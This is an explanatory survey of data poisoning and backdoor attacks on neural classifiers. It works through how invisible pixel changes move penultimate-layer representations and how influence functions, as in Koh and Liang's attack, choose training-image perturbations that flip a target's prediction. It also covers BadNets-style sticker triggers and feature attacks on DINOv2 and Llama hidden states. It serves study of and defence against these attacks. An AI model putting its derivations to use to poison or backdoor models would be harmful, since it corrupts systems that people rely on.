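# Sensitivity of penultimate-layer representations to input perturbations and data poisoning

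## What are penultimate-layer representations and data poisoning?

A neural network classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph, one label from a fixed list. Each of its layers turns one vector of numbers into another, and the penultimate-layer representation of an input is the vector that the last layer receives. Data poisoning means changing or adding training examples to alter what the trained model does. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) reports that changing training photographs in ways no viewer could notice altered the model's answers on other photographs. The representations of the changed photographs moved about as far as a typical member of a class lies from the centre of that class.

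### A feature extractor and a linear head

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) gives the standard description of such a network. Each layer multiplies its input vector by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each entry, and applies a simple non-linear function to every entry. The results are the layer's activations. After many such layers, the last one computes a score for each class as a weighted sum of the activations it receives, and the softmax formula turns the scores into probabilities.

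That makes the last layer a natural place to cut the network in two. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of poisoning research, write φ for everything before the cut, the feature extractor, and treat the final layer as a separate function on top of it. The usual name for that final layer is the linear head. So φ(x) is the representation of an input x, and the score of class k is

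zₖ = wₖ · φ(x) + bₖ

where wₖ is a list of weights, one for each entry of the representation, bₖ is a single number, and the dot means "multiply entry by entry and add up". The probability of class k is exp(zₖ) divided by the sum of exp(zⱼ) over all the classes j.

Koh and Liang ran their experiment on Inception v3, an image classifier from Google. *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues, 2015) describes the network. Its input is an image of 299 by 299 pixels with three colour values each, or 268,203 numbers. Most of the layers slide small filters across the image, and together they reduce it to a grid of 8 by 8 cells with 2,048 numbers in each cell. A pooling step then merges the 64 cells into one vector of 2,048 numbers, which is the representation. The head maps this vector to 1,000 scores, one for each category in the ImageNet contest,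 which uses a large collection of labelled photographs. The head has only about two million of the network's nearly 25 million weights, so nearly all of what the network has learned is in φ.

### The decision boundary between dogs and fish

Koh and Liang took Inception v3, already trained on ImageNet, kept φ fixed, and trained a new head to tell dogs from fish using 900 photographs of each animal. The classifier labeled 591 of 600 test photographs correctly. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) later built the same classifier for their own attack in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* and measured 99.5% accuracy before any poisoning.

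With two classes a single score is enough:

s(x) = w · φ(x) + b

A positive score means fish and a negative one means dog. The representations for which the score is exactly zero form the decision boundary. If representations had two entries, the boundary would be a straight line across a sheet of paper. With 2,048 entries it is the flat equivalent, a plane of 2,047 dimensions, and w is the direction at right angles to it. (The same boundary is anything but flat when drawn among the raw pixels, because φ is non-linear.)

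If a change to the image moves its representation by a vector d, the score changes by exactly w · d. A displacement parallel to the plane therefore doesn't change the score, however long it is, while a displacement along w changes it as much as a displacement of its length can. So whether the prediction changes depends on the direction of the displacement as well as its length.

Training means choosing w and b to minimize a penalty, the loss, averaged over the 1,800 training photographs. The loss on one photograph is log(1 + exp(−y·s(x))), where y is +1 for a fish and −1 for a dog. A fish with a score of 5 has a loss of about 0.007. A fish with a score of 0, on the boundary, has a loss of 0.69, and one with a score of −5, deep on the dog side, has a loss of about 5.

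The training algorithm lowers the average by making many small adjustments to w. Each photograph's contribution to an adjustment is the vector y·φ(x) times a factor between 0 and 1. The factor is close to 0 if the photograph is far from the plane on the correct side, and close to 1 if it is far from the plane on the wrong side. Easy photographs therefore hardly affect the plane, while a few hard ones can affect it a lot.

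A training image's contribution to the head always lies along φ(x), and its pixels affect the head only through φ(x). Two photographs with the same representation and label therefore have the same effect on the head, even if they look different to a person. This is the most important property for poisoning, because anyone who can move a representation without visibly changing the picture can change what the head learns from it.

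### Frozen-feature training and end-to-end training

All of this assumes that φ stays fixed and only the head learns, which is called frozen-feature training. Koh and Liang point out that for the dog-versus-fish task, this amounts to ordinary logistic regression (the two-class model just described) on the 2,048 numbers that Inception v3 produces. People train this way to save time and computing power. Gu and colleagues note that training a large image network often takes weeks on many processors, whereas starting from a trained network can often give excellent results after a few hours on one.

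Shafahi and colleagues counted 2,048 trainable weights in the head and 1,801 training examples, the original 1,800 plus one poisoned image. Because there are more weights than examples, they argue, the head can fit every training example, including the poisoned one, as long as no image appears twice. (Strictly, the representations must be linearly independent, which is a slightly stronger condition.) The head can therefore fit an unusual example with almost no effect on how it classifies the rest.

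End-to-end training uses the same loss but adjusts every layer, so φ changes along with the head and the representation of an unmodified photograph can drift during training. The algorithm can then fit a difficult example either by tilting the decision plane or by changing φ to move the example's representation. With frozen features it can only tilt the plane, so an attack that relies on that tilt may fail when the earlier layers are also trained.

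End-to-end training can start from pretrained weights instead of random ones. Shafahi and colleagues also trained every layer of a scaled-down AlexNet this way on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. Cinà and colleagues reserve "fine-tuning" for training only the head, but other writers use the word for adjusting every layer of a trained network. Readers therefore need to know which layers were updated to interpret a poisoning result correctly.

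### Kinds of data poisoning

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) defines data poisoning as an attack in which the adversary controls part of the training data by inserting or modifying examples. The attacker often doesn't need to break into any system. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020) observe in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* that the makers of large datasets collect material from anonymous sources on the web, so an outsider can put doctored files online and wait for a bot to collect them. An attacker who wants to poison a company's spam filter can send email to its staff.

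The oldest aim of data poisoning is to make the model worse overall, which is called indiscriminate poisoning. NIST gives the example of a 2008 attack on spam filters, in which the attackers wrote spam containing long runs of words from ordinary mail. A filter trained on those messages came to associate the ordinary words with spam and began to block legitimate email. Such attacks are hard to hide because anyone who tracks the model's accuracy will see it fall.

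Targeted poisoning is much harder to notice. The attacker wants the model to get one chosen input, the target, wrong and to behave normally otherwise. In the running example, the target might be a particular photograph of a fish that the attacker wants the classifier to label a dog. If that photograph were one of the 600 in Koh and Liang's test set, the error would lower measured accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points. Shafahi and colleagues give the example of a retailer who wants a spam filter to catch a competitor's email without ruining the filter.

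In a backdoor attack, the attacker teaches the model to respond to a trigger pattern, then adds the trigger to any input they want the model to get wrong. Gu and colleagues did this by adding pictures of stop signs with a sticker on them, such as a yellow Post-it note, to the training data and labelling them as speed-limit signs. Accuracy on ordinary signs fell by less than 1%. Goldblum and colleagues explain that the attack works because the content of such a picture contradicts its label. The sticker is the only thing in the picture that predicts the label, so a model that minimises its loss comes to rely on it.

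The same experiments show that poisoning can damage φ itself. Gu and colleagues retrained the backdoored American sign network to recognise Swedish signs, and its accuracy was still 25% lower on average when the trigger was in the picture. According to Goldblum and colleagues, a basic backdoor like this can survive if the new owner retrains only the final layer, but it almost disappears if they retrain every layer.

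Some papers, including *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), count backdoors as targeted attacks. The narrower usage of Cinà and colleagues is more helpful here because it separates targeted attacks, which leave the test input unchanged, from backdoors, which require tampering with both the test input and the training data.

Poisoning attacks also differ in whether the attacker changes only the label, only the input, or both (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025, *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*). Label flipping changes only the label, for example by labelling photographs of dogs as "fish". Gu and colleagues changed both by adding a sticker and relabelling the sign. Clean-label poisoning changes only the input and leaves each example with the label a person would give it. For example, an attacker might slightly alter the pixels in a photograph of a dog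 and leave it labelled "dog".

Mislabelled poison is powerful and easy to make. An attacker who controls the labels and wants one fish photograph classified as a dog can add that photograph to the training set, labelled "dog", and let the model memorise it. *Checkerboard* (2026), a paper on backdoor triggers, points out that a human checker may notice the mismatch between picture and label. Attackers also often have no control over labels. NIST gives the example of malware detection, where anyone can submit a file but antivirus software assigns the label. This lack of control is the main reason researchers study targeted attacks mostly in their clean-label form.

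In a clean-label attack, the changed images are correctly labeled, but they can still look plainly damaged. Goldblum and colleagues complain that many published clean-label attacks allow changes large enough to see. Koh and Liang's attack is stricter than the term requires, because their changed photographs look the same as the originals.

### How poisoning differs from adversarial examples

Tiny changes to images are better known from another kind of attack, adversarial examples, in which someone alters an input at test time so that a trained model gets it wrong. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes small changes, chosen to be as harmful as possible, that make a network give a wrong answer with high confidence. In the standard illustration, which the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) reproduces, a network labels a photograph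 a panda with 57.7% confidence, then a gibbon with 99.3% confidence after a slight change to the pixels. The change is smaller than one step on the 256-step scale of an ordinary image file, so saving the picture in that format would erase it, according to *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018).

The person who altered the panda changed only the model's input. In targeted poisoning, the attacker changes the training data and leaves the test photograph alone. The resulting model differs from the one clean data would have produced, and it misreads the photograph. A backdoor attacker tampers with both the training data and the test input, but a backdoor still differs from an adversarial example. Goldblum and colleagues stress that one trigger works on almost any input and on any model trained on the poisoned data, whereas an attacker usually has to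 compute an adversarial change for a particular image, and such changes transfer less well between models.

Both attacks on the dog-versus-fish classifier are easier if a small change in pixel values can move φ(x) a long way. To fool the finished classifier, an attacker changes a test photograph until φ(x) crosses a fixed plane. To poison the classifier, the attacker changes a training photograph so that its representation moves, and training then tilts the plane until the untouched target lies on the wrong side.

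Koh and Liang's observation raises three questions. The first is how far a small change to an image can move its representation. The second is whether that movement explains why the poisoned photographs worked. A few training examples can easily change the predictions of a head that has more weights than training examples, and the attack might owe its success to that as much as to the distance the representations moved. The third, which Koh and Liang raised themselves, is whether a defender who looks at the representations might detect a change that is invisible in the pixels.

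## How far can a small input change move a representation?

The length of a displacement means little on its own. Multiplying every entry of the representation by ten and dividing the head's weights by ten leaves the classifier's scores unchanged but makes every displacement ten times as long. Pixel distances also depend on scale, because some software stores brightness from 0 to 1 and some from 0 to 255. Comparing a change in an image with the change it causes in the representation therefore requires a reference distance in each space.

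### Displacement measured in class radii

Koh and Liang compare the change in a representation with the mean distance between a training example and its class centroid, the average position of its class. For dogs and fish, each centroid is the average of 900 representations, and the mean covers all 1,800 photographs. We call this mean the class radius, R_φ. The same calculation on raw pixels gives R_pix.

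If a change δ to the pixels moves the representation from φ(x) to φ(x+δ), then

relative displacement = ‖φ(x+δ) − φ(x)‖ / R_φ

relative pixel change = ‖δ‖ / R_pix

amplification = relative displacement / relative pixel change

The double bars mean Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A relative displacement of 1 means that the image's representation has moved as far as a typical member of its class lies from the centre. Koh and Liang's poisoned photographs had a relative pixel change below 0.01 and a relative displacement of around 1, an amplification of roughly a hundred or more.

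The same quantity can also be written as

amplification = (‖φ(x+δ) − φ(x)‖ / ‖δ‖) × (R_pix / R_φ)

The first factor is the gain, which is how much φ stretches this particular change. The second is how much φ compresses the ordinary differences between members of a class. Photographs of dogs differ enormously pixel by pixel, but a network that recognises dogs has to give them similar representations. As an invented example, suppose the class radius is 130 in pixels and 10 among representations, and a change of length 1 moves the representation by 2. The gain is only 2, but the amplification is 2 × 130/10 = 26. So the amplification can be large even if the network isn't especially unstable, as long as φ compresses ordinary variation without compressing the attacker's change.

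This measure treats a class as if it were round, but real classes can be wide in some directions and thin in others. Moving an image's representation by half a class radius along a direction in which the training data hardly vary can put it farther out in that direction than every other member of its class.

### Half a grey level in every pixel value

On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, half of one of an image file's 256 levels is 0.5/255, or about 0.002, and saving the image erases any change smaller than that. If each of the 268,203 values in an Inception image changes by half a level, the length of the whole change is

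‖δ‖ = (0.5/255) × √268,203 ≈ 0.00196 × 518 ≈ 1.0

Changing a single colour value from its minimum to its maximum also gives a change of Euclidean length 1.0. A clearly visible dot can therefore have the same Euclidean length as an invisible change spread over the whole picture.

If a typical dog photograph differs from the average one by a quarter of the brightness range at each value (a plausible round figure, not a measurement), then R_pix is about 0.25 × 518 ≈ 130. The relative pixel change from the haze is then about 0.8% of a class radius.

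To see what such a haze can do, take one entry of the representation, φᵢ. If the changes are small, each one contributes its own size times the rate at which φᵢ responds to that pixel value, the partial derivative gⱼ:

φᵢ(x+δ) − φᵢ(x) ≈ g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g_dδ_d

where d is the number of pixel values. This is the first-order Taylor approximation. The terms it leaves out shrink with the square of the change, so they vanish faster than the change itself does.

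Suppose every gⱼ has size 0.001, with some positive and some negative. Changing one pixel value by half a grey level then moves φᵢ by about two millionths. If the attacker changes every value by half a grey level, raising those with a positive gⱼ and lowering those with a negative one, all 268,203 contributions have the same sign and φᵢ moves by about 0.53. If the signs of these changes are random instead, most contributions cancel and φᵢ typically moves by about 0.001. The aligned change moves φᵢ about 518 times as far, which is the square root of the number of values.

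### The Jacobian, the worst direction and a random one

The representation has 2,048 entries, each with its own row of derivatives. Together the rows form the Jacobian J, a table of 2,048 rows by 268,203 columns, and the approximation for the whole representation is

φ(x+δ) − φ(x) ≈ Jδ

A small input change δ moves the representation by approximately the Jacobian times δ. The rule also applies to inputs other than images, and *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) applies it to a language model, with random noise added to the vectors that encode the input words.

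The length of Jδ depends on the direction of δ. J maps a set of perpendicular input directions to perpendicular output directions, scaling each by a factor called a singular value (σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0). The longest possible displacement is σ₁‖δ‖, which an attacker gets by choosing δ along the direction that belongs to σ₁. If the representation has 2,048 entries, J has at most 2,048 non-zero singular values, so there are at least 266,155 independent directions in pixel space along which, to first order, a very small change doesn't move the representation.

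A random change of the same length spreads itself evenly. On average, each of the d input directions receives 1/d of its squared length, and the share in direction i adds σᵢ²‖δ‖²/d to the squared displacement. The sum of all the σᵢ² is the square of the Frobenius norm ‖J‖_F, which is also the square root of the sum of all the squared entries of J. The typical (root-mean-square) displacement is therefore

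‖δ‖ × ‖J‖_F / √d

and the worst direction beats the random one by a factor of σ₁√d / ‖J‖_F.

The dimensions of J limit this factor. If all 2,048 singular values are equal, ‖J‖_F is √2,048 times σ₁, and the factor is √(268,203/2,048), or about 11. If only one is non-zero, ‖J‖_F equals σ₁, and the factor is √268,203, or about 518. In any network of this size, an attacker who knows the worst direction can move the representation at least 11 times as far as random noise does, and possibly hundreds of times as far.

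Measured singular values are far from equal. *Numerical Instability and Chaos* (Islam, Villarreal and colleagues, 2026) computed the Jacobian of the representation in the language model Llama-3.1-8B with respect to an input vector, each consisting of 4,096 numbers. For the prompt "The capital of France is", the largest singular value was 615.3, the second 386.9, the fiftieth 31.1 and the last about 0.000000003. These values imply that the typical gain in a random direction is between 11 and 53, compared with 615 in the worst direction.

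Chosen changes affect predictions more than random ones do, too. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) trained a small network on handwritten digits in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, the paper that introduced the term "adversarial examples". Changes chosen to fool the network, with a root-mean-square size of 0.058 of the brightness range, made it misread every training image. Random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors, and noise of size 0.3, about five times as large as the chosen changes, caused errors on only 5% of the images.

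### Why layers amplify and why the product bound is loose

In many networks, the non-linear function in each layer is the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero and never enlarges the difference between two inputs. The layer's weight matrix can enlarge that difference, and the next layer can enlarge it again. If each of ten layers doubled a change, the change would become 1,024 times as large. By the chain rule, the Jacobian of the whole network is the product of its layers' Jacobians.

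This suggests a simple safety guarantee. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the smallest number L such that any change to the input changes the output by at most L times as much. For a matrix, L is the largest singular value, and for the ReLU it is 1. *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (2018) explains that if one function stretches changes by at most k₁ and the next by at most k₂, applying both stretches them by at most k₁k₂. Multiplying the largest singular values of all the layers therefore gives an upper limit for the network. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) still presents this product as the basic bound for a feedforward network.

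Szegedy and colleagues computed an upper bound on how much each layer of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, can amplify a change in its input. The bounds are 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11 for the five convolutional layers, and 3.12, 4 and 4 for the three fully connected ones. The first seven layers produce the penultimate-layer representation, and their bounds multiply to about 198,000, not counting AlexNet's normalisation layers, which would add their own factors. No single bound exceeds 11, but *Parseval Networks* (2017) points out that a network's Lipschitz constant can grow exponentially with its depth.

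The real displacement can be much smaller than the bound given by multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants. For example, if one layer multiplies the first entry of a two-entry vector by 10 and the second by 0.1, and the next layer does the opposite, each layer has a Lipschitz constant of 10, so the bound is 100. But the two layers together return the original vector, so the true constant is 1. The bound is tight only if the output that each layer stretches most lies in the direction that the next layer stretches most. The bound can also be loose because it has to hold for every possible input, including inputs that look nothing like photographs, and because it ignores the ReLUs that output zero for a given image and so block part of the change.

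For these reasons, a large product doesn't show that harmful changes exist, although a small one guarantees that tiny changes can't do much, as Szegedy and colleagues noted in 2013. The largest singular value of the Jacobian at a particular image is a much better guide, since it gives the exact worst case for very small changes to that image. Islam and colleagues argue that even this number is often "overly pessimistic" for a large network. That criticism is fair for random errors but matters less for poisoning, where the attacker chooses the direction of the change.

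Growth with depth isn't steady in practice either. *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers* (2025) follows adversarial changes through the layers of a vision transformer, a network that splits an image into patches and passes information between them. The effect stays local in layers 0 to 2, spreads in layers 3 to 8 and grows further in layers 9 to 11. The share of affected neurons peaks there at 60–70% on the loosest cut-off, then drops sharply in the final layer. *Chaos in reason* (2026) reports that in a language model, a small change grows rapidly in the first few layers, levels off in the middle and shrinks in the last ones. The two studies used different kinds of change and different measures, so they can't settle where amplification happens in general, but in neither does the change appear to grow by a constant factor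 per layer.

### Giving one image the representation of another

The most direct demonstration that tiny input changes can move a representation a long way predates Koh and Liang's attack. In *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2015) took two unrelated photographs, a source and a guide, and looked for a version of the source whose representation was as close as possible to the guide's. They used a standard optimisation program to adjust the pixels step by step, and limited the change to each pixel value, usually to 10 of the 256 grey levels.

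The experiments mostly used CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet whose penultimate layer has 4,096 entries, and over 20,000 source–guide pairs. The main measure was the distance between the altered source and the guide, as a fraction of the original distance between the two images. This fraction averaged 0.32 with a limit of 5 grey levels, 0.12 with 10 and 0.05 with 25. Attacks on the second convolutional layer were much less effective, leaving 0.79 of the distance at a limit of 5 and 0.66 at a limit of 10. In 100 random pairs at a limit of 10, the classifier gave the altered photograph the guide's label 95 times and never gave it the original label.

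Sabour and colleagues compared how far each altered photograph's representation moved with the average distance between the representations of two photographs from the source's class, rather than with the class radius. At a limit of 10, 92% of the representations moved farther than this average. The average is never smaller than the class radius and is usually about 1.4 times as large, so at least 92% of the representations moved by more than one class radius.

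These results don't show that changes as small as Koh and Liang's can do this. Ten grey levels per value is 20 times their half a level. Changing all 154,587 of CaffeNet's input values by 10 levels moves an image about 16% of a class radius in pixel space, using the same rough figure of a quarter of the brightness range. The amplification is then above 6, far short of a hundred. This is only a lower limit, because the optimiser stopped at a particular target and some pixel values may have changed by less than 10 levels.

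The experiment also tested the first-order rule. Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed adversarial examples on networks being too linear. If so, the Jacobian at the source image should explain them. Sabour and colleagues replaced φ with its linear approximation at that image and ran the same optimisation. The resulting images never got closer to the guide than 80% of the original distance, whereas with the real network the remaining distance fell to 50% or less even for early layers. This is probably because ReLUs switch on and off as the pixels change, so the Jacobian at the source image soon stops describing the network. An attacker can avoid this problem by recomputing the Jacobian after every small step. For changes of this size, the Jacobian at the source image predicts the first step well but not the total distance.

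The effect does not require training. An untrained CaffeNet gave nearly the same results as the trained network when its random weights were set so that the weight vectors in each layer were at right angles to each other. The remaining fraction at the penultimate layer was then 0.34 at a limit of 5 and 0.12 at a limit of 10, compared with 0.52 and 0.26 for ordinary random weights. Sabour and colleagues concluded that the effect may come from the architecture itself. This fits the argument about aligned changes, which requires many inputs but does not depend on how the network got its weights.

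The method sometimes failed on low-resolution pictures and hand-drawn characters unless the limit was so loose that traces of the guide became visible. On a version of CaffeNet fine-tuned on photographic styles, the optimiser often stopped before it got close to the guide. The altered photographs were also specific to the network they were made for. Other networks misclassified 54% of them on average, but usually not as the guide's class.

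### Image encoders in 2025 and 2026

Many image systems now use an encoder trained without labels, or on images paired with text, and add a small head for each task. The encoder plays the role of φ, and anyone who changes its output affects every head.

Shams, Islam and colleagues (2025), in *Are Vision Transformer Representations Semantically Meaningful?*, repeated the source-and-guide experiment on vision transformers for medical images. They measured the image changes by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a logarithmic scale on which higher numbers mean smaller changes. At 40 dB, the root-mean-square change is 1% of the brightness range, or about 2.5 grey levels, and each additional 20 dB divides it by ten. The table converts their average PSNRs to grey levels and lists the classifier's accuracy before and after the changes.

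| Images | PSNR | Change in grey levels (root mean square) | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retinas (APTOS2019) | 42.55 dB | 1.9 | 81% | 5% |
| Retinas (RFMiD2020) | 43.47 dB | 1.7 | 87% | 27% |
| Skin lesions (dermaMNIST) | 53.05 dB | 0.57 | 74% | 52% |
| Blood cells (bloodMNIST) | 55.53 dB | 0.43 | 91% | 18% |

On the APTOS2019 retinal images, the altered image's representation had a cosine similarity of 0.84 with the guide's and 0.34 with the original image's. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.) The blood-cell result is the most interesting for poisoning because the average change is about as small as in the Inception example. The two results aren't quite equivalent, though, because the method allowed single values to change by up to 0.10, or roughly 25 grey levels, and a small average can include some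 large changes.

Self-supervised encoders, which learn from images without labels, are no more stable. In *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025) ignored the heads and pushed an image's representation as far as possible from the original, measured by cosine similarity. At a PSNR of 40 dB, the attack cut the accuracy of the smallest DINOv2, a popular self-supervised encoder, from 96.3% to 7.9% on a classification task. Its mean average precision at retrieving pictures of the same building fell from 82.1 to 0.6 out of 100 on the easiest test set. The largest DINOv2 did slightly better at retrieval, falling from 85.2 to 7.4.

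Ordinary image corruptions had very little effect on the same small encoder. Its accuracy was 95.8% under heavy JPEG compression, 94.5% under blurring and 95.3% with the brightness doubled. These corruptions change the image far more visibly than the attack does, so this much newer network is also more sensitive to a change in a chosen direction than to one in an arbitrary direction. *Robustness Tokens* (2025), which also attacked the features directly, likewise calls DINOv2 "extremely vulnerable".

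How far an altered image moves a representation depends on the encoder φ, so changing φ can undo the displacement. Pulfer and colleagues altered images to attack the public DINOv2 encoder, then tested the same images on versions that had been trained further. Accuracy was 0.2% on the original encoder, 10.4% after LoRA, which trains only small added matrices, and 92.4% after retraining every layer. The fully retrained encoder no longer moved the representations far enough to cause many errors.

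None of these papers reports the relative displacement. They give cosine similarities and drops in accuracy, as does *Beyond Classification* (2025), which compares DINOv2's summary vector for an image before and after an attack. A cosine similarity of 0.34 could be a large displacement in one encoder and an ordinary one in another, depending on how similar two images of the same class usually are. A drop in accuracy shows that representations crossed a boundary, but not how far they moved relative to the width of a class. The recent evidence therefore supports the claim that tiny input changes move modern representations a lot, but it doesn't include a measurement of a modern encoder's amplification. Anyone with the encoder and a labelled training set could easily fill this gap, since computing the class radius takes one pass over the data.

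### Hidden states of language models

A language model's equivalent of the penultimate-layer representation is its last hidden state, the vector that a final matrix turns into a score for every possible next word. Islam and colleagues changed the input to Llama-3.1-8B by different amounts and studied how this vector moved. When the change had length 0.1, only directions with large singular values produced large displacements, as the theory above predicts.

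With a perturbation of one ten-billionth, the pattern disappeared. Every direction tried gave a similar gain, because the computer's rounding errors were now as large as the signal. Most perturbations this small had no effect, and a few caused a sudden jump. Averaging over repeated noisy runs removed the artefact. A single run gave a gain of over 900 in the worst direction, which is impossible for a network whose largest singular value is 615, and averaging a hundred runs reduced it to about 600. Estimating a Jacobian by making a tiny input change and dividing the output change by its length can run into the same problem. Half a grey level is millions of times larger than these perturbations, so rounding error doesn't explain why the representations of the poisoned photographs moved.

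The gain of 615 can't be converted into an amplification, because Islam and colleagues give no class radius and a model that predicts the next word has no obvious classes from which to calculate one. The comparison with photographs also fails in practice, because an attacker who poisons a text dataset has to change whole words or characters and can't make small changes directly to the vectors that the model computes from them.

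## How does influence turn a changed training image into a changed prediction?

Moving a training photograph's representation helps an attacker only if training then changes the head in a way that changes the target's prediction. Finding a useful alteration by trial and error would mean retraining for each attempt, with 1,800 photographs to choose from and 268,203 pixel values in each. Koh and Liang avoided this search with influence functions, which statisticians developed in the 1970s and 1980s. An influence function gives a first-order estimate of how a trained model changes when one training example gets slightly more or less weight.

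### Giving one training example more weight

Let θ stand for all the weights that training adjusts, and L(z, θ) for the loss on an example z, which consists of an image and its label. Training on n examples finds the weights θ̂ that minimise the average loss:

R(θ) = (1/n) [L(z₁, θ) + … + L(zₙ, θ)]

At its minimum θ̂, R has no slope in any direction, so its gradient ∇R (the vector of its derivatives with respect to the weights) satisfies ∇R(θ̂) = 0.

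Now give one example z a little extra weight ε. The new weights θ̂_ε minimise R(θ) + εL(z, θ), so

∇R(θ̂_ε) + ε∇L(z, θ̂_ε) = 0

Let Δ be the difference θ̂_ε − θ̂. For small changes, ∇R(θ̂_ε) is approximately ∇R(θ̂) + HΔ, where H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of R at θ̂. The term ∇R(θ̂) is zero. The other gradient already has the small factor ε in front of it, so evaluating it at the old weights causes an error of order ε² only. What remains is HΔ + ε∇L(z, θ̂) ≈ 0, or

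Δ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

The rate −H⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂) is the influence of z on the weights. The extra weight on z pushes the model to lower the loss on z, and H⁻¹ converts that push into a change in the weights. The same push moves the weights a long way in directions where R is nearly flat but hardly moves them where R curves steeply, because the losses on the other examples rise quickly there.

An example normally has weight 1/n, so deleting it amounts to setting ε to −1/n. We can check the resulting estimate on a model that computes an average. Let θ be a single number and the loss ½(θ − x)², so that θ̂ is the mean of the data and H is 1. Suppose ten numbers average 5 and one of them is 14. The gradient of its loss is 5 − 14 = −9, so the formula estimates that deleting it lowers the mean by 0.9. The other nine numbers average 4, so the mean actually falls by 1. The estimate is slightly too small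 because the derivation ignores the drop in curvature from removing one of the ten examples.

The derivation requires a loss that is twice differentiable and bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point. Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights satisfies both conditions. In Koh and Liang's test of such a model on 55,000 handwritten digits, the estimated effects of deleting single images closely matched the actual effects of deleting them and retraining.

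### Changing the pixels of one training example

Changing a training image from x to x + δ is the same as deleting the old example z and adding a new one, z′, with the same label. The weight 1/n moves from z to z′, which gives

change in θ̂ ≈ −(1/n) H⁻¹ [∇L(z′, θ̂) − ∇L(z, θ̂)]

(Koh and Liang reverse the sign in one intermediate line, although their final formula is right. Rosser, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *Infusion*, a later attack built on the same idea, print the line correctly.)

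This formula requires the weight 1/n to be small but puts no condition on δ. It works equally well for replacing a word in a sentence or flipping a label. If δ is also small, the difference between the gradients is approximately [∇ₓ∇L(z, θ̂)]δ, where ∇ₓ∇L is a table of mixed second derivatives with one row for each weight and one column for each pixel value. The chain rule then gives the effect on the loss of a target zₜ:

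change in target loss ≈ −(1/n) ∇L(zₜ, θ̂) · H⁻¹ [∇ₓ∇L(z, θ̂)] δ

The perturbation influence is everything that multiplies δ here. It consists of 268,203 numbers, one for each pixel value in the training photograph. Each number is the rate at which the target's loss rises when that pixel value is increased and the model is retrained.

Koh and Liang omit the factor 1/n when they define this quantity but include it when they explain how to compute it. With 1,800 examples, the definition therefore overstates the effect by a factor of 1,800. Omitting 1/n doesn't change the signs or relative sizes of the values, and the attack uses only the signs, but predicting how much the target's loss will rise requires the factor.

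The Hessian has one row and one column for each trained weight. Inverting it is manageable for 2,048 weights but impractical for millions, so Koh and Liang never compute the inverse. They first find the vector v = H⁻¹∇L(zₜ, θ̂) by an iterative method that needs only products of H with a vector. The perturbation influence is then −1/n times the gradient of the scalar v · ∇L(z, θ̂) with respect to the pixels. Backpropagation computes all 268,203 derivatives at once. Because v depends only on the target, the attacker computes it once and reuses it for every training photograph.

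### Three factors for a head on frozen features

For the dog-versus-fish classifier, θ is just the head w. The training photograph has representation h = φ(x), and the target has representation hₜ. If every representation gets an extra entry that always equals 1, the constant b becomes part of w.

Let u be the model's doubt about a photograph, defined as one minus its confidence in the photograph's label. If the classifier gives a photograph labelled "dog" a 77% probability of being a dog, u is 0.23. The gradient of the loss is −u·y·h, so easy photographs, where u is close to 0, contribute almost nothing to training.

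A displacement d of the representation changes this gradient both directly, because h changes, and indirectly, because the doubt depends on h. Differentiating −u·y·h with respect to h gives

−u·y·I + u(1−u)·h·wᵀ

where I is the identity matrix and h·wᵀ is the table whose entry in row i and column j is hᵢwⱼ. Multiplying this by the Jacobian J of φ gives the whole mixed derivative. With d = Jδ, the effect on the target's score is

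change in target score ≈ (1/n) hₜ · H⁻¹ [u·y·d − u(1−u)(w·d)·h]

The term u·y·d is the effect of moving the photograph while the model's doubt about it (u) stays the same. The other term covers the change in u. A photograph that moves towards the decision plane gets a larger u and so has a larger effect on the head. This term is zero if the displacement is parallel to the plane.

To make the model classify a target fish photograph as a dog, an attacker has to lower its score. According to the formula, they can do this by moving a dog training photograph's representation towards the target's, or by moving another fish training photograph's representation away from it. The training photographs keep their correct labels in both cases. For the u·y·d term, the most effective direction is H⁻¹hₜ rather than the straight line between the training and target representations.

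The size of the effect depends on three things besides the number of examples and the target itself:

- the sensitivity of the feature extractor, J, which determines how far an invisible change δ can move the representation, and in which directions
- the model's doubt about the training photograph, u, which multiplies both terms
- the inverse Hessian, which magnifies displacements in directions that the other training photographs constrain weakly.

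Because J and H⁻¹ are matrices, the effect depends on the direction of the displacement as well as its length. An attacker can produce a large effect only if a small change to the pixels moves the representation far along a direction that the data constrain weakly.

### Strongly and weakly constrained directions

For this model the Hessian is

H = (1/n) Σ uᵢ(1−uᵢ)·hᵢ·hᵢᵀ

plus a term for the penalty on large weights. It has 2,048 perpendicular directions along which it acts as simple multiplication by a number, the eigenvalue. The eigenvalue is large if the training representations extend far along a direction and small if they hardly extend along it at all. Koh and Liang describe the Hessian as measuring the "resistance" of the other training points.

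Suppose the eigenvalue is 0.25 along one direction and 0.0025 along another. The inverse multiplies displacements by 4 along the first and by 400 along the second. If the target's representation extends equally far in both directions, and we consider only the u·y·d term, the same displacement has 100 times the effect along the second direction.

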